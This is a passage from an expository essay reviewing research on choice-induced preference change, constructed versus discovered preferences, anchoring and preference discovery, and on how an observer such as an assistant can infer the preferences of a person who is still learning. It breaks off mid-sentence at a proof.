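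There is little other evidence that the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues retested people after three years but, as Izuma and Murayama point out, did not report a significant difference from the control condition at that stage.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic objected that these experiments relied on deception, imaginary decisions and vaguely described options. They tested the effect with lotteries for real money. One of their eight target lotteries paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants, picked at random, first chose between each target and a plainly worse lottery, such as one whose chance of the higher prize was five percentage points lower. Others chose between each target and a plainly better one, so chance determined whether a person took or rejected the targets. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor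 plainly worse, such as one that paid £3.70 with a probability of 38% and £1.70 otherwise.

The analysis covered the 586 people who never picked a plainly worse lottery. Those who had initially chosen the targets chose them again 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had initially rejected them chose them 6.02 times. The researchers registered their plan in advance and aimed for a sample with an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2).

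This is good evidence that taking an option does not automatically make people value it more, but it doesn't show what happens after a hard choice. People don't feel torn about turning down a plainly worse lottery, or need to ask themselves why they preferred more money. They also have less to work out when they judge a lottery with its odds and prizes on the screen than when they judge a holiday or a face.

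### Shoppers who stay with a product

People outside the laboratory also seem to become more attached to what they have already chosen. Peter Riefer and colleagues analysed purchases of beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt by more than 280,000 British shoppers (Neuroscience News, 2017; Hornsby and Love, 2020, *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*). The longer someone had been buying the same product, the less likely they were to switch. When the researchers sent out coupons, people who had recently switched brands were twice as likely as others to use one to try something new. In earlier studies with monetary rewards, by contrast, people became more likely to try an uncertain option the longer they had stayed with a known one.

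A mixture of loyal and fickle shoppers could produce a similar pattern even if none of them changed. Suppose half of all shoppers switch on 10% of their trips and half on 50%. The overall chance of switching is 30%. Among those who have stayed with a product for five trips in a row, about 95% are the loyal kind, so the chance falls to 12%. Riefer described the trend as occurring within individual rates of exploration that were stable over years, which suggests that the mixture is not the whole explanation. But sales records don't measure how much people like what they buy. Someone might keep buying a yogurt out of habit, or because they find each pot as good as they expected.

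### Values that move from one choice to the next

A long series of choices among the same items can show that people's preferences change, without a second round of ratings. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between pairs of those snacks, with each snack appearing seven times, for a chance to eat one they had picked.

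People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were more likely to repeat their choice if the two occasions were close together. Under the standard Boltzmann model, choices of the lower-priced snack would come from independent noise around fixed values, so the spacing between the two occasions would not affect how often people repeated their choice.

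Zylberberg and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, Reval, that starts with each person's stated prices. After every choice, it adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts the same amount from the rejected one. The δ that best predicted people's choices averaged $0.18. If someone prices crisps at $1.50 and chocolate at $1.40 but then picks the chocolate, a δ of $0.18 raises the chocolate to $1.58 and lowers the crisps to $1.32.

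The updated values also predicted how long people took to decide, even though the algorithm had not used decision times. They matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that tracks value, better than the stated prices did. When the researchers estimated the change in value separately for each snack, the chosen snack's value usually rose by more than the rejected snack's value fell.

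Zylberberg and colleagues tested whether Reval was only correcting inaccurate prices, which would be Chen and Risen's artefact again. They ran it backwards, from the last choice to the first. If a snack's value never changed, a choice would give the same information about that value wherever it came in the series, and both directions should fit equally well. Running Reval forwards fitted better in this experiment and in one of the others they reanalysed. In another, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, the direction made no significant difference. Even the backward version predicted choices better than the stated prices did, so inaccurate prices may explain part of the improvement.

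The reversed-order test shows that values changed, but something other than the choices could have caused this. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that people's state of mind changes slowly. A hungry person may care more about filling snacks for a while, and seeing French fries may remind someone that they want something salty. Suppose crisps are worth $1.70 to a person who craves salt and $1.30 at other times, the person craves salt half the time, and chocolate is always worth $1.50. If they pick the crisps, they must be craving salt. If the craving has a 90% chance of lasting until the next choice, the crisps will then be worth $1.66 on average, compared with their long-run average of $1.50. To an observer, the choice would seem to have added 16 cents to their value.

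To test whether this idea could explain their results, the researchers adapted the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence about the options adds up until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The standard version draws fresh noise at every moment. In theirs, the noise in a snack's value is correlated from one moment to the next, and when the snack comes up again, its value continues from where it left off. In the fitted model, the correlation between noise values one second of deliberation apart was about 0.11.

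When Zylberberg and colleagues simulated people with this model and analysed the simulated choices with Reval, they got values of δ similar to those of real people, even though a choice in the model never raises or lowers a value. Reval also fitted the simulated choices better when run forwards than backwards, as it did for the real participants. This is because the simulated people's values start close to their stated prices and gradually drift away, so the prices are most out of date at the end of the session, where the backward version starts. Zylberberg and colleagues present the model as a proof of principle and say that other processes could produce the same results.

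### Attributes that enter the decision late

People may also change their ratings because a hard choice makes them think about something they had ignored. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange very highly, mostly for their taste. When the person has to choose between them, they cannot decide on taste alone, so they think about health and take the orange. They are still thinking about health when they rate the two again.

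Suppose the chocolate scores 9 for taste and 2 for health, and the orange scores 8 and 9. If the person gives taste 90% of the weight in the first rating and health the rest, the chocolate is ahead, 8.3 to 8.1. If taste gets 75% in the second rating, the orange is ahead, 8.25 to 7.25. The orange has gained 1.2 points relative to the chocolate, which is the spread, even though the person still thinks each snack is as tasty and as healthy as before.

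Lee and Pezzulo compared three drift-diffusion models. The first collects evidence about each snack's overall value. The second collects evidence about pleasure and nutrition separately. The third does the same, but also lets the evidence about one attribute start later than the evidence about the other. They fitted each model to the choices and response times of 457 people from two earlier experiments, who had rated snacks before and after choosing between them. They then simulated the same choices and used the evidence at the end of each decision to calculate the difference in value between the snacks. The simulated spread was the increase from the difference in the person's first ratings to this final difference. If the first ratings favored one snack by 0.1 and the final evidence favored it by 0.4, the spread was 0.3.

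| | Average spread after hard choices | Average spread after easy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Plain model | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Separate attributes | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Separate attributes with different starting times | 0.23 | −0.01 |

All three models produced more spreading after hard choices than after easy ones, but about three or four times as much as real people showed. Even the plain model did this, and its underlying values never change. Its spreading comes entirely from noise that happened to favour the chosen option, so greater spreading after hard choices is poor evidence that a preference has changed.

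The effect of attributes on spreading is a better test of the models. People's ratings spread more when two snacks have different strengths, like the chocolate and the orange, than when they have the same strengths and weaknesses. Only the models with separate attributes reproduced this.

Lee and Pezzulo conclude that cognitive dissonance isn't needed to explain why ratings spread apart after a choice. Their simulations don't establish this, because they show only that deliberation could cause the spread. Lee and Pezzulo also have to assume that people's later ratings resemble the values they had reached when they chose, because nobody has a model of how people produce the ratings.

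Some evidence from eye tracking and brain imaging suggests that preferences change before people choose. Voigt (2022), in *Where do our preferences come from?*, describes an experiment in which the time people spent looking at an item during a hard decision predicted how its value to them would change, even after accounting for which item they chose. Brain activity during the decision also predicted the change. But the change appeared in later ratings only for choices that people remembered making, so people may need to remember a choice for the change to last.

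### Preferences pulled towards past choices

In Hornsby and Love's model, by contrast, the choice itself changes the preference. They describe each option by its attributes, such as a beer's taste and the colour of its label, and treat a person's preference as a point in the same space. The closer an option is to that point, the more the person likes it. The distance d from the preference p to an option o is

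$$d = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(o_j - p_j)^2}$$

where j runs over the attributes and w is how much attention the person pays to each one. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with −d as the reward and a parameter γ (gamma) in place of β.

After each choice, the preference moves in whatever direction would have made that choice more likely. For a choice between two options, with c for the chosen one and r for the rejected one, the rule works out as

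$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \eta\,\gamma\,w_j\,(1 - P_c)\left[\frac{c_j - p_j}{d_c} - \frac{r_j - p_j}{d_r}\right]$$

Here η (eta) is a learning rate, and P_c is the probability the model gave the choice before the person made it. The term in square brackets moves the preference towards the chosen option and away from the rejected one. Because of the factor 1 − P_c, a surprising choice changes the preference a lot and a predictable one barely changes it, whereas Reval makes the same adjustment every time. The model updates the attention weights in the same way.

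Suppose two beers both score 0.2 for taste, and their labels score 0.8 and 0.2 for colour. A person's preferred taste and colour both start at 0.5, and the person gives each attribute an attention weight of 0.5. Both beers are then 0.3 away from these preferences, so the person has a 50% chance of picking each. If they pick the first, with γ = 10 and η = 0.01, their preferred colour moves from 0.5 to 0.55. Their preferred taste stays at 0.5 because the beers taste the same, so the pull towards the chosen beer and the push away from the other cancel out. They now have a 62% chance of picking the first beer again.

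When Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 such choices, the simulated drinker came to strongly prefer the kind of beer it had happened to favour early on, and paid more attention to the label's colour. They expect real people to develop less extreme tastes, since real products overlap more and sometimes run out.

Because the preference concerns attributes, this model predicts that a choice will also affect how much people like things they have never seen. Hornsby and Love tested this by asking 1,003 people online to design toy robots, and analysed the answers of 966. In each of ten rounds, a participant picked three features for their robot and then saw a frowning "anti-robot" made from the features they had rejected. Both robots then turned round to show random patterns on their backs. One pattern appeared only on the participant's robot, one only on the anti-robot, and one on both.

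As the model predicts, participants tended to rank the pattern unique to their own robot first, the shared pattern second and the anti-robot's pattern last. They moderately preferred their own robot's pattern to the anti-robot's (r = 0.39, where r is an effect size between 0 and 1), but their preference for it over the shared pattern was very small (r = 0.09). The experimenters had also told participants that the anti-robot disliked their design, so participants may have ranked its pattern lower simply because they disliked the anti-robot.

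A second experiment used opinions that people already held. Hornsby and Love asked Americans to vote for one of two fictional candidates who differed only in a trivial trait, such as liking cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed randomly assigned, opposing views on abortion, immigration or trade. The 953 participants in the analysis rated their own view from 1 to 100, with higher numbers for the right-wing position. The median rating was 56 among people whose chosen candidate held the right-wing view and 39 among those whose candidate held the left-wing one.

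Most of this difference came from people who leaned Republican, whose medians were 82 and 49.5. Among those who leaned Democrat, the medians were 40 and 31.5, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). Participants said straight away how much they agreed with "your candidate's newly revealed opinion", so some may have been showing loyalty to their candidate without changing their minds about abortion or trade.

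### Whether the choice causes the change

All of these models can explain why someone who picks crisps over chocolate keeps picking crisps. Hornsby and Love would say that the first choice made the person like crisps more. Lee and Pezzulo would say that the person changed their view of crisps while deciding. Zylberberg and colleagues would say that the person may have been craving salt all along, and the choice only revealed it. If the choice itself makes people like crisps more, an assistant that gets someone to pick crisps once will have changed what they want.

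The corrected free-choice studies are evidence against the idea that rankings change only because cravings drift over time. Both of Chen and Risen's groups made the choice and the second ranking back to back, but in opposite orders, so a slow drift should widen the gap between the chosen and rejected items by a similar amount in each group. If the gap widens more when people choose before re-ranking, something about making the decision has an effect. That effect could still come from deliberation, because people who have chosen have also compared the two items closely.

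Researchers could test whether thinking about a choice or making it changes preferences by interrupting people before they choose. They would show someone two snacks, give them time to decide, and cancel half of the decisions at random just before the person answers. Eye movements could indicate which snack the person was leaning toward. If thinking is what changes preferences, people's later ratings should change as much after cancelled decisions as after completed ones. If committing to a choice matters, ratings should change less after cancelled decisions.

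To separate the effect of choosing from that of a passing state of mind, researchers would need to influence the choice without affecting the state. They could repeat the snack experiment and attach a small bonus to one snack in some pairs, picked at random so that it is unrelated to who craves salt. If choosing a snack makes people like it more, the bonus should make them more likely to choose that snack later, after the bonus is gone. The lottery experiment used a similar method and found no effect, but people had little left to discover about its options. The bonus would also have to be small enough that people do not see it as their reason for choosing, since someone who thinks they took a snack for the money learns nothing about their taste.

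Researchers could also give people something salty halfway through the session. A preference that came from a craving for salt should then fade, while one that came from earlier choices should remain. Testing posters or music would also help, because their value depends less on hunger, and Zylberberg and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond food. Testing whether a liking for crisps spreads to salted nuts would not help, because it should spread whether people crave salt or their earlier choices pulled their preferences towards salty snacks.

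A passing mood can't explain Hornsby and Love's results, because they assigned patterns to the robots and political views to the candidates at random after people had chosen. But every participant designed their own robot and picked their own candidate. If people who were given a robot or candidate at random came to favour its pattern or views just as much, the cause would be having a robot or candidate of their own rather than choosing it.

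## Whether preferences are discovered or made when people are asked

Many experiments on choice began by asking people to rate snacks or say what they would pay for them, and treated the answers as values people already had. But someone who says they would pay $1.50 for a bag of crisps may not have had a figure in mind until they were asked. Psychologists and economists disagree about where the figure comes from.

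On one view, people construct their preferences when asked. Paul Slovic argued in the 1990s that the way an interviewer asks for a preference helps to create it. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne traced this to limited attention and memory. People cannot store a ranking of everything they might be asked about, so they put one together from whatever the question brings to mind. Baruch Fischhoff allowed that people have ready answers to familiar questions, but thought that they must derive the rest from a few basic values and may overlook some of those values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a well-known example from this tradition, in which people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the two figures are equivalent.

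The economist Charles Plott defended the other view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He held that people have stable preferences but don't fully know them at first. Their choices look erratic while a task is new, but come to reflect those preferences after practice with feedback and something at stake.

Both views allow for answers that settle over time. If people are discovering a preference, their final answers should be the same whatever the first question was, but the first question may have a lasting effect if they are constructing one.

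### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A 90% chance of winning £10 and a 15% chance of winning £60 are each worth £9 on average. When choosing between gambles like these, many people take the safer one, but they put a higher price on the long shot when they price each gamble separately. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported this pattern, called a preference reversal, in 1971.

A common explanation is that a price has to be in pounds, so people start from the prize and adjust it downwards for the risk of winning nothing, but usually not far enough. Someone who adjusts 80% of the way from the prize to the average payout will price the safe gamble at £9.20 and the long shot at £19.20. When people choose between the two, they don't have to name a sum, and they give more weight to the safe gamble's high chance of winning.

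Such a person can lose money without any bad luck. A trader could sell them the long shot for £19.20, let them swap it for the safe gamble, which they prefer, and then buy the safe gamble back for £9.20. The person would have no gamble and £10 less than they started with.

An observer that learned from this person's choices would rank the safe gamble higher, and one that learned from their prices would rank the long shot higher. More data of the same kind would only make each observer more confident in its own ranking. Random error can't explain the conflict, because people make the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe gamble higher, much less often. In 1979 Plott and David Grether tested whether the pattern would disappear when people played for real money, and it did not.

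### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Few people price gambles in daily life, but they can be just as unsure what they would pay for ordinary goods. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the class with the highest digits offered $55.64 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16.09. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lesser one.

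The other five experiments used unpleasant experiences, mainly a high-pitched noise, because these have no market price for people to remember. Participants heard a sample, so they knew what they were pricing. They then answered a hypothetical question containing an arbitrary figure, called an anchor, such as whether they would hear the noise again for 10¢. Finally, they stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear noises of various lengths.

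| What people valued | Low and high anchors | Average after the low anchor | Average after the high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60 seconds of noise | 10¢ and 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| 100 to 600 seconds of noise | Social security digits below and above the median | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 60 seconds of noise, priced by auction | 10¢ and $1 | 67¢ | $2.11 |
| Longest noise people would bear to avoid a vinegary drink | 1 minute and 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

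The prices were still orderly. In the experiment with 10¢ and 50¢ anchors, which had 132 participants, the average price rose from 28¢ for 10 seconds to 49¢ for 30 seconds and 66¢ for 60. The ratios between one person's prices were about the same whichever anchor they had seen. A rough formula for the price of a noise lasting d seconds is therefore

$$\text{price} = s \times v(d)$$

where v(d) is how bad that noise is compared with other lengths, and s is a scale that depends on the anchor. Ariely and colleagues call the combination "coherent arbitrariness". Anyone who saw only how prices changed with duration would think that they came from a fixed preference.

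Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone whose range for an ordinary wine runs from $5 to $30 will easily refuse it at $40 and accept it at $4, but they might accept or refuse it at $25. If they accept, they will price a better wine above $25 to be consistent.

To test this, the researchers played 44 people three different noises, with anchors of 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three figures, so the order should not have mattered if people treated the anchors as information. But people who had started at 90¢ and just seen the 10¢ anchor asked for 63¢ to hear the last noise, while those who had started at 10¢ and just seen 90¢ asked for 45¢.

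Other researchers have had trouble repeating the effect on prices. Jason Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) gathered 53 studies of buying and selling prices and reports that early results were strong and consistent, while later ones were weaker and less consistent. According to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019), this inconsistency is specific to preferences, since the classic anchoring tasks replicate well.

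*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of all kinds of judgement, combined 2,601 results and put the overall effect at 0.83 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone who has seen a high anchor gives a higher answer than someone who has seen a low one about 72% of the time. But an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports that the effect shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number, when people had incentives, and when they knew more about the subject. A new experiment with 1,968 people confirmed that knowledge reduces the effect but did not find that incentives do. Social security digits are practically random, so the keyboard result from one class of 55 is probably far larger than the usual effect. This objection applies less to the noise experiments that used round sums of money, although participants may have taken those sums as a hint about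 the going rate.

### Practice, feedback and markets

If people have stable underlying preferences, experience should make their answers more consistent. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) collects several results on this question. One of them, by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker, separates the effect of practice from that of feedback on the Allais paradox, a kind of inconsistency in choices between gambles. In a typical version, someone prefers a sure £30 to an 80% chance of £40, but also prefers a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so a person who weighted the value of each prize by its probability would choose the same way both times. Repeating such choices reduced the inconsistency only when people also got feedback.

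The gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up often narrows with repetition too. When James Cox and Grether had people price gambles in repeated auctions, their bids largely matched their choices by the fifth round of one type of auction. So preference reversals seem to be at least partly due to inexperience.

But people can also become consistent by copying one another. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in the Cox and Grether auctions adjusted their bids to the market price. In their own auctions for noise, 53 people bid in groups of six to eight, and the bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds. But groups with the 10¢ anchor did not move towards groups with the $1 anchor. Participants earned an average of 8¢ per noise in the 10¢ groups and 59¢ in the $1 groups. Someone who watched only one group would have seen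 prices converge, as they would if people were discovering a preference.

In other experiments, people learn something other than their tastes. Delaney and colleagues cite a finding that bids converge on an item's "true induced value" with repeated choice. An induced value is a sum that the experimenter promises to pay for the item, so the bidders were learning how to bid, not discovering how much they liked the item.

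### How much people try before they stop

Discovering preferences takes time, and people may stop before they finish. Delaney and colleagues tested this with 646 people in an online shopping game. In each round, participants spent a budget of 3 or 6 on bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, or on whichever of ten imaginary fruits were available. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points. Participants first saw only a guess at that value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some games and 49 in others. They had to buy one unit of a fruit to learn its true value. Games lasted 10 or 20 rounds.

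A fruit that looks worse than bread can still be worth trying. Suppose its estimated value is 60 points, with an error of up to 25 points either way, and the person has a budget of 3 and 15 rounds left after this one. Buying one unit in place of bread loses 5 points on average. But the fruit has about a 40% chance of being worth more than bread, and if it is, the difference averages about 10 points. If the fruit is available in half of the remaining rounds and nothing else beats bread, the person could buy about 22 more units, so learning the fruit's value is worth roughly 90 points.

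Participants did not explore much. By the end of the 20-round games, 89% had tried every fruit that looked better than bread, but only 58% had found every fruit that really was better. About 86% tried nothing new in the last three rounds, and 75% in the last five. Some of this was sensible, since a discovery in the final round comes too late to use, but most participants had stopped trying new fruits well before then.

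People's beliefs also became too pessimistic. Their starting guesses were right on average, but the ones that were too low tended to last, like the low estimate of the desk facing the wall. After 20 rounds, people undervalued the fruits they had never tried by 15 points on average. Their choices had become stable by then, and an observer might have mistaken them for settled preferences. The losses were small, about 5% of possible earnings in the last round, but Delaney and colleagues expect worse with houses, jobs and partners, which are much harder to try out. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), they argue that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences, and that the resulting loss may never fall to zero.

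*Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026) studied real tastes by having 140 people choose a style of music 50 times, listen to a one-minute sample each time, and rate it out of ten. Some chose among familiar styles such as pop and classical, and the rest among unfamiliar traditional music from four continents. The familiar group concentrated on fewer styles after about 12 rounds, while about half of the unfamiliar group spread their choices almost evenly throughout the session.

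Lévy-Garboua and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and ratings. The model started from how often people said they listened to each style and estimated how much they would come to like it. The average gap between predicted and eventual liking fell from 2.28 points to 0.43 for African music, and from 1.88 to 0.50 for pop and rock. This suggests people had something to learn even about pop and rock, though how often someone listens to a style is a crude measure of how much they expect to enjoy it.

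Exploring more did not always lead to higher ratings. In the unfamiliar group, people who explored a lot in the first 12 rounds and people who explored little both gave average ratings of 4.87 over the session. Ratings also fell in the second half in both groups, probably because people were tiring of the styles they had played most.

Neither experiment shows that the tastes existed before people sampled anything. Delaney and colleagues assigned the values themselves, and the music model assumes that each listener has a fixed underlying taste for each style. The shopping game does show that people can stay wrong about their preferences even when a correct answer exists.

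Other people may also decide what someone gets to sample. In the theoretical paper *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) consider firms and platforms that design the sequence of a consumer's experiences. A designer who knows which of the consumer's estimates are wrong can choose experiences that stop the consumer from learning and make the errors worse. So even if preferences already exist to be discovered, a person's beliefs about them can depend on who chose what that person sampled.

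### Known tastes and uncertain exchange rates

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people can know how much they dislike a noise without knowing what that is worth in money. After pricing the longer noises, the 90 participants in that experiment ranked five minutes of the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds. The anchor had no significant effect on the ranking. In the three-noise experiment, the anchor also had no significant effect on whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. These results suggest that people had discovered how unpleasant the noise was and constructed only its price.

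The drink experiment in the table doesn't fit this division so well. Offered two minutes of noise or the vinegary drink, an average participant would have taken the drink after the low anchor and the noise after the high one. That choice involved no money, so an anchor can also change which of two experiences people prefer. The experiments that found no such effect were small, with 90 and 44 people, and could have missed a modest one. As with noise and money, nobody has much practice trading noise for the drink.

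People don't need such an exchange rate when one option is plainly better, as a shorter noise is better than a longer one. But they need one to price a single option, and they can then miss even large differences in quantity. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. In another study, people priced small and large quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced one each.

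People are more likely to discover a preference than to make one when the choice is familiar. Anchoring is weaker when people know more about what they are judging, and research that Delaney and colleagues cite suggests that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain to begin with. Feedback also helps people discover their preferences. Someone who buys coffee every day soon finds out whether they like it, but someone who gives to a charity may never learn what the gift achieved. Delaney and colleagues name charity and the value of the environment as cases where people may be unable to judge a good even after "consuming" it.

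In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which people who had sampled an experience directly were still unsure whether it was good or bad. Such ambiguous experiences are the hardest case for Plott's hypothesis, because people have already had the feedback that was supposed to reveal their preferences.

### What an assistant should estimate

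If preferences are discovered, an assistant should try to satisfy the person's informed preferences, but it should also estimate how much they currently expect to like each option. A statement such as "I wouldn't enjoy facing the wall" is evidence of what they expect. The shopping game suggests that such statements will be too negative on average about options the person has never tried, so an assistant that treats them as accurate will recommend too few new things.

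If preferences are constructed, the assistant should look for what stays the same when the question changes. In the noise experiments, that was how bad people found one length of noise compared with another. An assistant that knows this can choose the shorter of two noises for someone, but it can't tell whether to accept 50¢ on their behalf for a noise they would price at 40¢ after a low anchor and 60¢ after a high one. Averaging the two answers would wrongly imply that the person has a precise price of 50¢. The assistant could instead estimate the range by asking in several ways, act by itself when an offer falls clearly outside the range, and leave the decision to the person when it falls inside.

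Asking in several ways has its own drawback, because early questions can influence later answers. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat asking about a preference as an intervention in how it forms. An assistant can reduce this influence by not suggesting a figure before the person has given one, but it cannot ask about a price without making the person think about price.

Developers who collect human judgements of AI outputs face the same difficulty. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who graded a language model's outputs to build automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs they had seen. The researchers called this "criteria drift". With only nine participants, the study can't show how common it is or how many grades it alters.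 Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biased judgement to the evaluation of open-ended text.

Criteria drift could be discovery or construction. A grader who notices after 50 answers that invented references bother them may have discovered something they would always have cared about. In that case their later grades are better informed, and the developer should have them regrade the early answers. But if the grader cares about references only because the first few answers happened to have bad ones, a different order would have produced a different standard, and regrading would apply this accidental standard to the whole set.

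Developers could find out which is happening by giving two groups of graders the same answers in opposite orders and then having everyone regrade them all. The groups should agree more the second time if the graders are discovering what matters to them, but keep disagreeing if the early answers set a lasting standard, as the first anchor did for the noises.

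## What an observer can infer from a person who is still learning

An assistant usually sees a person make one choice after another, and has to infer their preferences while they are still working them out themselves. It can rarely test those preferences by asking the same questions twice in different orders. Chan and colleagues call inferring preferences from such choices the inverse bandit problem. The person repeatedly tries options and experiences a reward each time. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and has to estimate each option's average reward.

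When Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he asked whether an observer could determine an agent's reward function by watching it while it learns instead of afterwards (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*). Most later methods assumed that the agent had finished learning.

That assumption can lead the observer to take evidence for one option as evidence for the other. Suppose a person can set up their desk to face the window or the wall. One layout gives them a good day 80% of the time and the other only 40%. The observer knows these figures, but neither the observer nor the person knows which layout is better. The person picks a layout at random on the first day, keeps it after a good day and switches after a bad one. They face the window for three days and then the wall for two.

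An observer that assumes the person already knows which layout is better, and picks it 90% of the time, counts three choices of the window and two of the wall and becomes 90% sure that the window is better. An observer that knows how the person learns can work out that the first four days were two good days and a bad one at the window, then a good one at the wall. Those outcomes have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.051, if the window is better, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.077, if the wall is better. So this observer is 60% confident that the wall is better. It learns nothing from the first choice, because the person would have tossed a coin whichever layout was better.

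### Five choices from a simulated learner

Chan and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake in simulations with four options. Each option gave a reward of either 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A simulated person made five choices. One observer knew the person's learning rule, while the other assumed that the person already knew the best option, chose it 90% of the time, and otherwise picked at random from all four.

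The second observer goes wrong from the first choice. It expects a knowledgeable person to choose the best option 92.5% of the time, including random picks that happen to land on it. After one choice, it therefore assigns a 92.5% probability to the chosen option being the best, but a person who knows nothing yet has a 25% chance of choosing the best option.

The researchers scored each observer by the logarithm of the probability density it placed on the true combination of the four reward chances after the fifth choice. Before it sees any choices, an observer spreads its probability evenly over every possible combination, so the density is 1 everywhere and its logarithm is 0. Each choice then moves probability towards some combinations and away from others. A positive score means that watching brought the observer closer to the truth, and a negative score means that its starting guess was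 better.

| How the simulated person chose | Log-density with the correct model | Log-density assuming a knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

An epsilon-greedy learner picks the option with the best average so far, except that 10% of the time it picks at random. For this learner, the observer with the correct model assigned the true rewards a density of 1.63, and the observer with the wrong model assigned them 0.79. After watching five choices, the second observer was about a fifth less confident in the true rewards than at the start. The same happened with Thompson sampling, described earlier, and with the upper credible limit rule, which adds an uncertainty bonus and some noise to each option's estimated value.

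The observer always did better with the correct model, but sometimes still learned little. Five choices from a Thompson sampler raised the density the observer assigned to the true rewards only to 1.02, so the main benefit of the correct model there was to prevent unwarranted confidence. Win-stay-lose-shift was much easier to interpret because each choice shows whether the last outcome was good. The Gittins index, an optimal strategy for a learner who values later rewards less, was too. Five choices from a person who already knew the best option raised the density to 4.7 (a log-density of 1.55).

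These scores cover the rewards of all four options, so they don't show how often each observer would have named the wrong favourite. None of the choices came from real people, and the researchers gave the first observer the exact rule that generated them, an advantage no real assistant has.

### How exploration reveals rewards

Watching a learner also has the advantage of giving evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who has always known that they like the window seat best will never sit by the wall, so an observer cannot tell whether they would mind it a little or hate it. A learner has to try sitting by the wall to find out, and how soon they give it up is evidence of how much less they like it.

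Guo and colleagues turned this into a method for estimating rewards. In one of the learning rules they studied, successive elimination, the learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls clearly below the best. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T choices in total, an option that the learner has tried n times is "clearly" worse when it trails by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

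The margin shrinks as the learner gathers evidence. When the learner drops an option, the option's shortfall from the best one must be about equal to the margin, so an observer who knows the rule can estimate the shortfall without seeing any rewards. If T is 10,000, an option dropped after 200 tries is worse than the best by about 0.61, and one dropped after 800 tries is worse by about 0.30.

A similar method works for upper-confidence-bound learners, which use a form of directed exploration and always pick the option with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus. When such a learner tries an inferior option and then goes back to its favourite, the sums for the two options must be nearly equal, so their average rewards differ by about as much as their bonuses. The observer can calculate the bonuses because they depend only on how often the learner has tried each option.

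In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the learner's policies, with recorded behaviour from each, and looks for a reward function that explains every change from one policy to the next. Guo and colleagues say this takes many recordings, whereas their own method needs only one sequence of choices.

### A limit on every method

However clever the method, there is a limit to what it can learn about an option that the person rarely tries. Let μ be the true average reward of an option other than the best, μ̂ the observer's estimate of it, and n the number of times the learner tries it. Guo and colleagues prove that

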